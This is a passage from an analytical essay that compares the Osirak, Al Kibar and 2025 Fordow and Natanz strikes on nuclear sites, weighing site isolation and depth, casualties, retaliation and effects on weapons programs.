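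The United States kept quiet about the raid for seven months because it feared that publicity would put Syria under "great pressure to retaliate". It briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but went public only when it judged that the danger had receded. Syria then denied everything but did not retaliate.

The delay in informing the IAEA gave Syria time to remove the evidence before inspectors came. The agency expressed regret that it had received the information late and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

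Most foreign governments did not object to the raid. North Korea condemned it, but Scheinmann (2017) is nearly right to say, in *Ten Years Ago, Israel Stopped Bashar al-Assad's Syria from Becoming Another North Korea*, that it provoked no international condemnation. Syria had not admitted to losing a reactor, so it could hardly lead a campaign like Iraq's in 1981.

The IAEA's board condemned Israel in 1981. In June 2011 the board found Syria in violation of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China voting against the referral. The Council took no action.

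Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018, and its ministers presented the admission as a warning to Iran. By then Assad was fighting a civil war with Russian help and had far more urgent problems than the 2007 bombing.

Al Kibar is the closest of these cases to the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja imagine under MAIM, in which the attacker does not have to reveal itself. Israel's silence prevented retaliation because Syria also wanted secrecy. If Syria had declared the reactor to the IAEA, Assad could have shown the ruins to the world, and staying silent would have done little to protect Israel.

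### How much isolation mattered

Isolation helped Syria keep the reactor secret, first from foreign intelligence and then from its own public. A canyon hid the building from view on the ground, and no city was close enough for its residents to see what the bombs had destroyed. Syria said the munitions had fallen on empty land, a claim that would have been much harder to make if the reactor had been in a suburb of Damascus.

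The site's isolation probably helped keep the death toll low, as did the early hour and the unfinished state of the reactor. No reliable count is public, and press reports that North Korean technicians died in the raid remain unconfirmed. The deaths of a few foreigners whose presence Syria and North Korea wanted to hide would have created less pressure to retaliate than the deaths of many Syrian civilians.

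Yet Syria had held back before without either advantage. In October 2003 Israel bombed a Palestinian militants' training camp near Damascus and announced the attack the same day. Syria complained to the Security Council but did not strike back. The camp was less sensitive than a reactor, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests Syria's military weakness might have been enough to prevent retaliation in 2007.

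Syria was weak, but it could have retaliated. It had ballistic missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and it was an ally of Hezbollah, which had fought Israel in the summer of 2006. Israel and the United States took the risk of war seriously enough to organize their public statements around it. Pressure on Assad to retaliate would have been greatest in the first weeks after the raid, so the calm after the American disclosure of April 2008 does not show that the two governments overestimated the risk.

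On this evidence, isolation reduced *w*, the deaths that follow a strike, mainly by making the raid deniable. Deniability had this effect only because Syria had a reason to deny the raid. Without that reason, the remote site would still have limited the number of dead, but Assad would have had to answer publicly for losing a reactor.

### What the raid did to Syria's program

Syria is not known to have finished a replacement for the reactor, but that proves little about the raid. Construction of the first reactor began around 2001 and ended in the summer of 2007. If Syria had started again at once and worked at the same pace, it would have finished a second reactor in about 2013, two years into the civil war.

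It is more telling that nobody has found even a partly built replacement from the three and a half years between the raid and the civil war. A halted purchase suggests that Syria cut back its nuclear work. Its atomic energy commission had been buying large quantities of barite, a mineral added to concrete to block radiation, but stopped the deliveries after the raid. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but a hospital project would have had no obvious reason to stop then. Syria may not have given up at once, since it salvaged equipment from the ruins that it said still worked.

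Syria's dependence on North Korea is another explanation. To rebuild the reactor, Syria would have needed North Korea's help again, while foreign intelligence agencies watched for a second site. No other country had built a reactor of this type in 35 years, and by 2008 the United States was using the exposure of Al Kibar to press North Korea in nuclear talks.

The raid did not destroy the fuel. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that samples taken in 2024 from one of three locations connected with Al Kibar contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate (Arms Control Association, 2025). In July 2026 Syria disclosed another site, where the agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, and Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically. The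 Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria appears to have kept roughly a full load of fuel for the destroyed reactor. Destroying the reactor still blocked the plutonium route for as long as Syria could not replace it.

How long the raid delayed a Syrian bomb depends on what the civil war would have done to an intact program. If the reactor had started in early 2008, it might have produced enough plutonium for one bomb within about a year. Syria would then have had to let the fuel cool, extract the plutonium in a plant that seems never to have gone beyond the planning stage, and build the weapon. It might have managed this before the war began in 2011, but only if everything went well. Otherwise the war could have stopped the program, and Islamic State later controlled the area around the reactor. Even if the raid prevented no bomb, it may have spared the region a working reactor in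 the middle of that war.

The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the IAEA's board closed its case against Syria on 9 September 2026. Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site* (2026) reports that Israel had threatened to strike again over the surviving material before the United States brokered an agreement for the IAEA to remove it from a secret location known as Site 99. Syria has since said that its uranium will stay in the country under the agency's surveillance.

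## How distance and depth shaped the 2025 strikes on Fordow and Natanz

Israel began bombing Iran before dawn on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board adopted a resolution against Iran over its safeguards obligations. The raids on Osirak and Al Kibar had each hit one reactor and ended within minutes. This time Israel attacked for twelve days, and its targets included air defenses, missile bases, fuel depots, generals and scientists as well as nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June with a single raid on three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base the next day, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

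*IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (Grossi, 2025), delivered to the Security Council a week into the war, lists the Israeli strikes. Details of the American strikes come from the Pentagon briefing of 22 June, which appears in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), and from a second briefing on 26 June by General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer.

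| Site | Israel, 13 to 19 June | United States, 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, enrichment plants | Surface plant, power supply and, apparently, underground halls | Two GBU-57 bombs |
| Isfahan, uranium conversion | Four buildings | More than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles |
| Fordow, enrichment plant in a mountain | No damage known to the IAEA | Twelve GBU-57 bombs |
| Khondab, unfinished reactor near Arak | Reactor and heavy water plant | No attack |
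| Karaj and Tehran, centrifuge workshops | Three buildings | No attack |
| Bushehr power reactor and Tehran research reactor | No attack | No attack |

The GBU-57 is a 13.6-tonne bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew 18 hours from the United States, each carrying two GBU-57s, which had never been used in combat. The first two bombs hit Fordow at 2:10 a.m., and the last missiles reached Isfahan about 25 minutes later. Caine knew of no Iranian shots at the aircraft.

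### Why Fordow needed an American bomb

Natanz and Fordow were alike in most ways that would matter to an attacker. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent at both, and both stood tens of kilometers from the nearest sizable city. Israel bombed Natanz on the first morning. An Iranian official reported limited surface damage at Fordow that day, but a week later the IAEA still knew of no damage there. Distance cannot explain why Israel treated the two plants differently. Israel also struck Isfahan, the least isolated of the three sites, on the first day.

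Depth is the better explanation. The main centrifuge halls at Natanz are also underground, but closer to the surface. Grossi at first saw no sign that Israel had hit them directly and thought the power loss might have damaged the centrifuges. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) then reported that satellite images showed direct impacts on the halls. Israel probably hit them with the GBU-28, a bomb of about 2.3 tonnes. HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency based in the United States, lists it among the bombs Israel used at Natanz. Fordow's halls are an estimated 80 to 90 meters underground, and Israel had neither the GBU-57 nor an aircraft that could carry it.

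The United States developed that bomb partly with Fordow in mind. Caine (2025) said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* that in 2009 an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies deeply buried targets, saw pictures of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and a colleague spent more than 15 years on that one site, studying its geology, its ventilation and the equipment that went in and out. They realized that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it and worked with industry to produce one. Caine's account, a tribute to the two officers, simplified the history, since the Pentagon had begun work on a very large penetrating bomb some years before 2009.

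HRANA says the bomb can penetrate more than 60 meters of earth and reinforced concrete, which is less than the estimated depth of Fordow's halls. That may be why the planners aimed at two ventilation shafts, which the plant needed for air and which Iran had covered with concrete in the days before the raid. At each shaft, the first bomb was to knock off the concrete cap. The next four were to fall down the open shaft at more than 300 meters per second and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare.

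Caine said that all twelve bombs went where the planners intended. But Grossi told the Security Council on 22 June that nobody could yet assess the damage underground, and official estimates of the resulting delay soon ranged from months to "many years", as the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports.

Israel had other ways to attack Fordow. It could have sent commandos, who had blown up an underground missile factory in Syria in September 2024, or kept bombing Fordow's entrances and power lines from the air. But a ground raid would have been much more dangerous, and Iran could have dug out blocked entrances. An air strike with a good chance of wrecking the centrifuges required President Donald Trump's consent.

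The depth of the facilities therefore gave the United States something close to a veto over an attack, which it had lacked at Al Kibar. Doubts among American intelligence agencies had kept Bush from bombing Al Kibar, but Israel bombed it anyway. In March 2025 the agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, yet Trump still attacked. Asked about the assessment on 22 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Trump had looked at all the intelligence and concluded that the program was a threat. Hegseth also blamed Iran for "stonewalling" in negotiations, for which Trump had allowed 60 days.

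Israel had also changed the choice Trump faced. It had spent nine days attacking Iran's air defenses and missile launchers, and Caine acknowledged that the American bombers took advantage of this on their approach. If Trump had held back, Iran would have kept its best-protected enrichment plant and had more reason than before to use it for a weapon. Fordow was too deep for Israel to destroy from the air, but Israel could still start a war that made an American strike easier and more urgent.

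The division of labor gave Iran notice and time, which an attacker able to hit every site at once would not have given. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to the IAEA (2025).

### Chemical and radioactive hazards

The gas in an enrichment plant's centrifuges is uranium hexafluoride. If a bomb releases it, it reacts with moisture in the air:

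UF₆ + 2H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4HF

One product, uranyl fluoride, is a toxic dust, and the other, hydrogen fluoride, burns the skin and lungs. Both can kill at close range. In 1986, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride burst at a plant in Gore, Oklahoma, and the fumes killed a worker. But the dust settles and the wind dilutes the hydrogen fluoride before either travels far.

The uranium itself is a lesser worry. It emits mainly alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but can do harm if people inhale or swallow the material. On 16 June, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the main concern inside Natanz was chemical toxicity and that workers could manage the radiation risk with respirators. An expert told DW that the bombed sites posed no Chernobyl-style danger but could endanger the public in some scenarios.

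A running power reactor is far more dangerous. Its fuel contains fission products and keeps producing heat after the reactor is shut down. For a reactor the size of Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, this heat is about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 megawatts after a day, so pumps must keep water moving through the core. Grossi warned the Security Council that a direct hit on Bushehr could cause a very high release of radioactivity, and that cutting the only two power lines supplying the plant could also cause the core to melt.

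In the worst case, he said, governments might have to evacuate people, keep them indoors or give them iodine tablets at distances of up to several hundred kilometers. A remote site gives little protection against a hazard that spreads that far, but a few kilometers may be enough against hydrogen fluoride. For the same reason, the Israeli and American bombing of Isfahan's complex, at the edge of a large city, caused no reported contamination outside the site.

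The IAEA reported normal radiation levels outside Natanz and Isfahan after the Israeli strikes, and Iran told the agency that off-site levels had not risen at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan after the American raid. On 27 June, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) reported normal levels across the Gulf region. The agency expected that the strikes had released some radioactive and toxic material inside the damaged buildings.

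Some of these readings are more independent than others. The agency relied on Iran's regulator for information about conditions around the bombed sites. The regional readings came through a 48-nation monitoring network, which would have detected a large release from a damaged power reactor but might well have missed a small uranium leak at Natanz. Still, Iran had little reason to hide contamination it could have blamed on its attackers, unless it feared a panic. According to HRANA, rumors of contamination in eastern Tehran did help drive people out of the city.

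As at Osirak and Al Kibar, Israel bombed a reactor that was not yet running. The target on 19 June was the unfinished reactor at Khondab, which contained no nuclear material. Israel did not attack the running reactors at Bushehr and in Tehran. Grossi had warned that an attack on the small research reactor in Tehran could have severe consequences for large areas of the city. Fear of fallout may not be the only reason Israel spared Bushehr. Russia supplies the plant's fuel and takes it back once spent, so the plant offers Iran no easy route to a bomb. When an Israeli military official mistakenly announced an attack on Bushehr, the military quickly retracted the statement, and governments in the region contacted Grossi directly with their concerns.

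### Deaths at the sites and deaths in the cities

The American raid seems to have killed nobody. The head of Iran's Red Crescent reported eleven people injured, four still in the hospital later that day. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, counts all eleven as civilians because no source identified them as anything else. It says some may have been relief workers stationed near the plants. After Israel's first strikes on the nuclear sites, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization had also reported no deaths, according to IRNA's *No casualties in Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025).

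Both officials spoke within a day of the attacks they described, and neither was covering the whole war. Iran also played down the damage during the fighting and was slow to acknowledge it afterwards (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Iran's government says at least 1,060 people were killed in the war*, 2025). Some deaths at the sites may have gone unreported, but a large hidden toll is unlikely because Iran was publicizing its civilian losses and planned to send evidence about the American raid to the International Criminal Court.

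Distance only partly explains this, because it protects a plant's neighbors but not its workers. The United States bombed in the middle of the night, nine days into a war in which Israel had already attacked Natanz and Isfahan, so Iran had strong reason to send most of the staff away beforehand.

The war as a whole killed more than a thousand people in Iran. A government spokeswoman put the toll at 1,062, including 276 civilians (26 percent), according to Shafaq News' *War toll in Iran* (2025). HRANA counted 1,190 dead, including 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it could not classify, so civilians made up between 37 and 63 percent of its count. A UN rapporteur's report, described by Iran International, cites non-governmental estimates of 40 to 60 percent. Iranian missiles killed 31 people in Israel, according to Israeli authorities cited by the OHCHR (2025), the UN human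 rights office.

Many Iranian civilians died because Israel targeted particular people in crowded places. HRANA reports that Israel killed at least eleven nuclear scientists, most of them at home, and that these attacks killed more than 60 people in all. That is four or five relatives and neighbors for every scientist. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, died with his 24-year-old daughter in a Tehran housing complex for professors. HRANA's report has some errors, including two different dates for one attack, so its totals are better treated as approximate.

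Commanders were also in the cities. On 15 June Israel fired missiles at the reported location of a meeting of senior security officials in Tajrish, a busy district of northern Tehran. The official toll was 12 dead, including a pregnant woman, according to Airwars. On 23 June Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison during visiting hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that UN investigators put the death toll at 80 and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

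The operation as a whole clearly did considerable harm, even though harm at the nuclear sites was low. One could fairly object that Israel had wider aims in this war, and that destroying centrifuges did not require the deaths at Evin. Other deaths are harder to separate from the nuclear strikes. Scientists who had built centrifuges could build them again, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* judges that killing them disrupted Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons in the short term. Israel also had to expect Iran to retaliate with missiles, which gave it a reason to attack launchers and commanders at the start.

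Israel attacked only the sites themselves at Osirak and Al Kibar, so an analyst could estimate *h*, the number of civilians the strike itself would kill, from the site alone. In Iran, that method would have given an estimate near zero and missed hundreds of civilian deaths. An analyst could make the same mistake with data centers. Moving one to a desert protects the people who would have lived beside it, but its engineers may still live in cities, and a rival might attack them too.

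### What the attackers said about casualties

Hegseth said on 22 June that the American operation "did not target Iranian troops or the Iranian people". Neither he nor Caine gave a casualty figure that morning. In his prepared remarks four days later, Caine described the bombs' fuses and angles of impact at length but again gave no casualty figure. Neither man said how many deaths the planners had expected or cited the sites' distance from cities as a reason for the strikes.

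Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Iranians at the start of the war that Israel was fighting their rulers, not them. On 16 June his defense minister, Israel Katz, threatened that the residents of Tehran would "pay the price" for Iranian missile attacks on Israeli civilians. Katz later said that Israel did not intend to harm them physically, but that those living near its targets would have to leave their homes. The Israeli military declined to comment on the attack in Tajrish.

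The evidence that expected civilian harm affected the decision is therefore weaker for Iran than for Osirak, where the Israeli government said publicly that it struck early because of the danger of fallout. The American planners may have taken the low risk to civilians for granted, or it may have made little difference to Trump. Their public remarks fit either explanation.

### Iran's attack on Al Udeid

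Iran could not ignore the American raid the way Syria had ignored Israel's in 2007. Trump announced the American raid within hours, and Iran had already declared the three plants to the IAEA, so neither side had a secret to keep. Iran had also been firing missiles at Israel since the first day of the war. It now had to decide how to respond to the United States, which had threatened to meet any retaliation with far greater force.

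On the evening of 23 June, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Caine said that the United States had received indications that morning of a coming attack and had moved most people off the base. About 44 American soldiers stayed to operate two Patriot air defense batteries, and Qatari crews fired alongside them. At least one missile got through, but Qatar and the United States reported no casualties. Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving early notice.

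Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, and that the base it attacked in Qatar was far from residential areas. Iran was claiming that its attack, like the American one, used a limited number of weapons against an isolated target. Within hours, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

The American raid killed no one at the nuclear sites, which may have made it easier for Iran to show restraint, since its leaders had no deaths to avenge. But Iran had shown similar restraint after a much more provocative attack in January 2020, when an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, one of its most powerful generals. Iran warned Iraq before firing missiles at a base there that housed American troops, and although many suffered brain injuries, none died. Fear of a larger war with the United States can explain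 both responses, regardless of where Fordow was located. Iran was even weaker in 2025, after losing many commanders and much of its air defense.

Depth affected the retaliation because it brought in the United States as a second attacker, which gave Iran a reason to fire on an American base in a third country. Iran's strike turned out to be harmless, but a missile that hit a crowded barracks might have drawn the United States further into the war. The ceasefire did not settle the dispute over Iran's program, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

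The Security Council met on the day of the American raid. A United Nations briefing called the raid a "dangerous escalation" and urged Iran to let inspectors assess the damage. The United States defended the raid as collective self-defense on behalf of its own forces and Israel. Russia's foreign ministry, quoted by CNN (2025), said the strikes flagrantly violated international law and were especially alarming because a permanent member of the Council had carried them out. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire, but the ceasefire came before any vote.

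The United States joined in condemning Israel in 1981, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any Security Council resolution against itself.

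## What the Osirak raid did to Iraq's weapons program

Historians still disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer, even after more than four decades and with access to Iraqi scientists' memoirs and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

Defenders of the raid say it closed Iraq's plutonium route and delayed Saddam by years that he never made up. According to Reiter, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the delay was up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, made a more modest and more plausible claim. He thought the raid only delayed the program, but long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, after which sanctions and inspections kept him from getting one.

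Critics answer that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium and that bombing it turned a hesitant effort into a large secret one. The study they cite most often, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), describes "mixed effects". According to the study, the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Fields and the Modern War Institute both quote the first finding and omit the second.

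### Iraq's program before the raid

Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon well before Israel attacked. In September 1975, when he was still vice president, he said publicly that buying the French reactors was the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, the general type Syria later built at Al Kibar. The reactor Iraq requested could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and sold Iraq Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium for weapons.

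The best evidence of Saddam's motives comes from Iraqi state records that American forces captured during and after the 2003 invasion. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses these records to argue that he wanted the bomb mainly for offensive reasons. Some of his remarks appear in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). He told officers in 1978 that if Arab armies advanced on Israel, Israel would threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the Arabs would have to stop unless they had their own. He believed that a bomb would counter that threat and let the Arabs fight a long conventional war to win back the land they had lost in 1967.

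Saddam made these remarks years before the raid, so they were not a reaction to it. But he had no clear plan for getting a bomb. At a private meeting in March 1979, he proposed pressing the Soviet Union for one, adding that "we only want one weapon".

Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, including the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran the program. According to the Arms Control Association, she found that the program was in "drift" just before the raid. Iraq had no large facilities outside the inspectors' view, and the scientists lacked steady political direction and basic organization. Saddam had also imprisoned two of his leading scientists. He suspected Hussain al-Shahristani of links to a banned religious party, and he jailed Jafar after Jafar complained about Shahristani's arrest.

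Scientists who had worked on a bomb for Saddam had a motive to tell interviewers that Israel had pushed them into it. One of them, Imad Khadduri, claims that the weapons program began only after the raid, which Reiter considers an overstatement. Another, Khidhir Hamza, wrote that in December 1979, before the raid, Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Jafar's imprisonment is harder to dismiss, since a leader in a hurry for a bomb would be unlikely to jail the physicist best able to run the project and keep him there.

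Brands and Palkki's findings are compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's because the captured recordings are evidence of what Saddam wanted, while the interviews concern what his government was doing about it.

### From a visible reactor to hidden enrichment

Saddam released Jafar in September 1981, three months after the raid, and put him to work on the program. According to Jafar, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a nuclear weapon in secret.

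Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the nonproliferation treaty. Leaving would have looked like a confession, while staying let IAEA inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins and allowed Iraq to pretend its nuclear ambitions had ended there. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise industrial buildings, hide their heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing. In a book reviewed by The Washington Times (2000), Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory argue that Saddam learned from the raid to split the work among hundreds of research units.

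Iraq kept pursuing reactors after the raid. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for rebuilding Osirak, but France insisted on supplying a new fuel, Caramel, that contained too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and France had shelved the project by 1984. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret plutonium reactor, Project 182, which it hoped to build partly with components salvaged from Osirak. The IAEA later found that the project had never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq dropped it in 1988, apparently to free resources for enrichment.

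Iraqi scientists tried several ways to enrich uranium. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they curve slightly more sharply and operators can collect them separately. Iraq also pursued centrifuges, with technology bought from West Germany, and eventually placed its main hope in them.

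Both methods suited a government hiding from bombers and inspectors. Separation machines and centrifuges could go into ordinary industrial halls at several sites, whereas Osirak was one large building at a known location, with foreigners inside. Neither method needed foreign reactor fuel, since Iraq could mine uranium or buy it abroad.

| | Before June 1981 | After June 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (Hamza's figures) | 400 | 7,000 |
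| Spending (Hamza's figures) | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Political priority | Inconsistent, with Jafar in prison | Saddam's personal attention, with Jafar eventually in charge |
| Method | Plutonium from a French-supplied reactor | Secret uranium enrichment |
| Exposure to outsiders | French technicians on site, regular IAEA inspections | IAEA inspections of declared material only |

### How close Iraq was by 1991

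The secret program was slow and wasteful. Fields describes its progress from 1981 to 1987 as fitful. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a hidden plant with 1,000. Jafar expected that year that the plant would be ready by 1993 or 1994. He thought Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by then and would add about half a bomb's worth each year after that. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that both enrichment methods together could have given Iraq enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997.

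After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered his scientists to make a single bomb quickly from highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq held under IAEA supervision. They were to enrich part of it further. The fuel included the 12 kilograms that France had delivered a year before the 1981 raid, which destroyed the reactor but not its fuel. Some UN inspectors later speculated that the bomb could have been finished by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because the scientists had yet to build the necessary centrifuges and still had several weapon design problems to solve.

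The Gulf War ended the program. Allied planners knew too little about the hidden sites, so the air campaign missed significant parts of the program, and inspectors on the ground found and dismantled the rest. American and Israeli intelligence had both failed to assess the enrichment effort properly, and Israel could hardly have stopped the program with a second raid when it could not identify the main buildings.

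### Where the growth figures come from

Many accounts of the raid repeat Hamza's figures, in which Iraq's program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter's 2005 article popularized these numbers. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reports an argument in which the political scientist Colin Kahl quoted Reiter on the program's growth. The Modern War Institute later wrote of a "tenfold increase" in scientists and money, though by Hamza's figures the increases were about 17-fold and 25-fold.

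Reiter's footnote cites Jafar's memoir and a 2003 CNN interview with Hamza, *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker*. Hamza gave all four figures within a few sentences of the interview, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq. He was promoting a book and told viewers that removing Saddam was the only solution.

Hamza is a poor witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar", and Khadduri says Hamza did little weapons research. Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to believe that he exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. Two prominent former American officials defended him. Jafar was in a much better position to know, so his memoir is better evidence for the figures, although Reiter does not specify in his footnote which ones it supports.

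People may also be misreading the figures. In the interview, Hamza said Iraq "had also invested" $400 million when Israel bombed the reactor, which sounds like the total spent up to then. If the $10 billion is also a total, covering 1981 to the Gulf War, annual spending rose from about $80 million to about $1 billion, or roughly 13-fold. Hamza gave no date for the 7,000 staff, so that number may reflect the program's peak rather than its response to the raid.

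Some of the growth in staff reflects Iraq's switch from a reactor to enrichment. France and Italy had supplied Osirak and its laboratories, and by one estimate hundreds of foreign technicians worked there. Hamza's figure of 400 appears to include only Iraqis. For enrichment, Iraq had to design, build and staff nearly everything itself, so it would have needed far more people to produce the same amount of bomb material. The program clearly grew a great deal, but Iraq's progress toward a bomb was smaller than the 17-fold increase in staff would suggest.

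### The case that the raid bought time

Much of the Israeli case rests on Saddam's own words. He wanted nuclear weapons as cover for a war of attrition, which made him a danger whether or not his program was well organized in 1981. He could have released Jafar at any time, and without the raid he would still have had the reactor.

Much then depends on whether inspectors could have kept Iraq from misusing the reactor. The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman doubted that they could in *The Bombing of Osiraq—Revisited* (1982). He noted that in late 1980, after the Iranian air raid, Iraq had shut out IAEA inspectors for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Other skeptics feared that Iraq would make plutonium between inspections, black out the cameras using the war as a pretext, and separate the plutonium in the shielded laboratories that Italy had supplied.

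Reiter argues that cheating would have been nearly impossible to hide. To make plutonium for one bomb, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians filed daily reports. The reactor would also have burned more fuel than ordinary research required, and France would have noticed the extra demand and could have cut off supplies. During the 1980 lockout, some French technicians stayed on site, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

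The argument is strong for most of the 1980s, but the French agreement guaranteed the technicians' presence only until 1989. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and immediately tried to turn safeguarded fuel into a bomb. If Osirak had survived, he might have done the same with whatever plutonium and enriched fuel were at the site. IAEA inspectors would probably still have been visiting, but they could only have reported a seizure, not prevented it. The 1990 attempt supports Feldman's distrust of inspections better than the brief lockout does, though he could not have known about it in 1982.

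Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter credits with the best defense of the raid, argues instead that losing the reactor drove Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply, scientific and engineering problems that it never overcame. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder. Tamsett weakens his case by assuming that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times what even Israel estimated.

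In *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea that the raid caused a large delay. In a passage quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear* (2011), he argues that Iraq would also have had to plan, build and run a plant to extract the plutonium, so the reactor was unlikely to have produced a bomb much faster than enrichment would. His point is weaker because Iraq was not starting from nothing. The Italian laboratories could have handled plutonium on a small scale.

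### Two timelines

The first scenario assumes that Israel never attacked, that the reactor started in September 1981, and that Iraq tried to make plutonium in it from the beginning. Reiter collects several estimates of the reactor's annual plutonium output. For each estimate, the table gives the date by which Iraq would have made enough for a bomb, assuming that a bomb needs 6 kilograms and ignoring the time to cool the fuel and extract the plutonium.

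| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | Mid-1982 |
| France | 4 kg | Early 1983 |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | Late 1984 |
| CIA | 1 kg | Late 1987 |

Donnelly's estimate of 10 to 30 years, which assumes the reactor did ordinary research, would fall outside the table. But if Iraq had devoted the reactor to plutonium and escaped detection, it would have had enough before the Gulf War, even by the CIA's figure. Whether anyone would have noticed therefore matters more than the long-disputed question of how much plutonium Osirak could make.

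Iraq would then have had to build the bomb. Reiter argues that it would not have managed this by 1991 either, since its scientists had not solved the design problems by then even with a much larger staff. He assumes they would have worked on design at the same pace, but they might have gone faster with plutonium in hand. Hamza thought Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, although in the same interview he said it had been difficult to cheat with the reactor.

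In the actual timeline, Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, and Iraq was seriously pursuing enrichment by the middle of the decade. Iraq was projected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb in about 1994, roughly 13 years after the raid, but the Gulf War interrupted the program.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, and by how long, depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Iraq had secretly made plutonium and finished a bomb in, say, 1989, the raid delayed it by five years. If inspectors had blocked the reactor route and Iraq had turned to secret enrichment in 1985, the same 13 years would have led to a bomb in 1998, so the raid hastened it by four years. If the program had continued without clear direction, it might never have produced a bomb for the raid to delay.

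The second and third cases seem more likely than the first for the 1980s, because the French were too closely involved with the reactor for Iraq to cheat for years unnoticed. If so, Pollack's argument is much weaker, since Iraq would probably not have had a bomb in time for the Gulf War even without the raid. The raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Saddam might otherwise have seized the reactor's contents after 1989.

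The raid may also have delayed Iraq's first bomb while increasing the number that could follow. The CIA estimated that Osirak would have supplied one bomb every six years, while Albright expected the enrichment plants to supply three a year by 1997. A government that cared mainly about surviving the next decade might still have preferred the risk of more bombs later to the risk of a first bomb sooner.

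### Whether the raid caused the expansion

The program expanded after the raid, but Saddam might have expanded it anyway. He had wanted a bomb for years, and even without the raid, the war with Iran gave him a reason to want a deterrent. In 1981 he spoke of needing protection against scientific advances in both Iran and Israel. However, the war also drained the money and staff that a weapons program needed.

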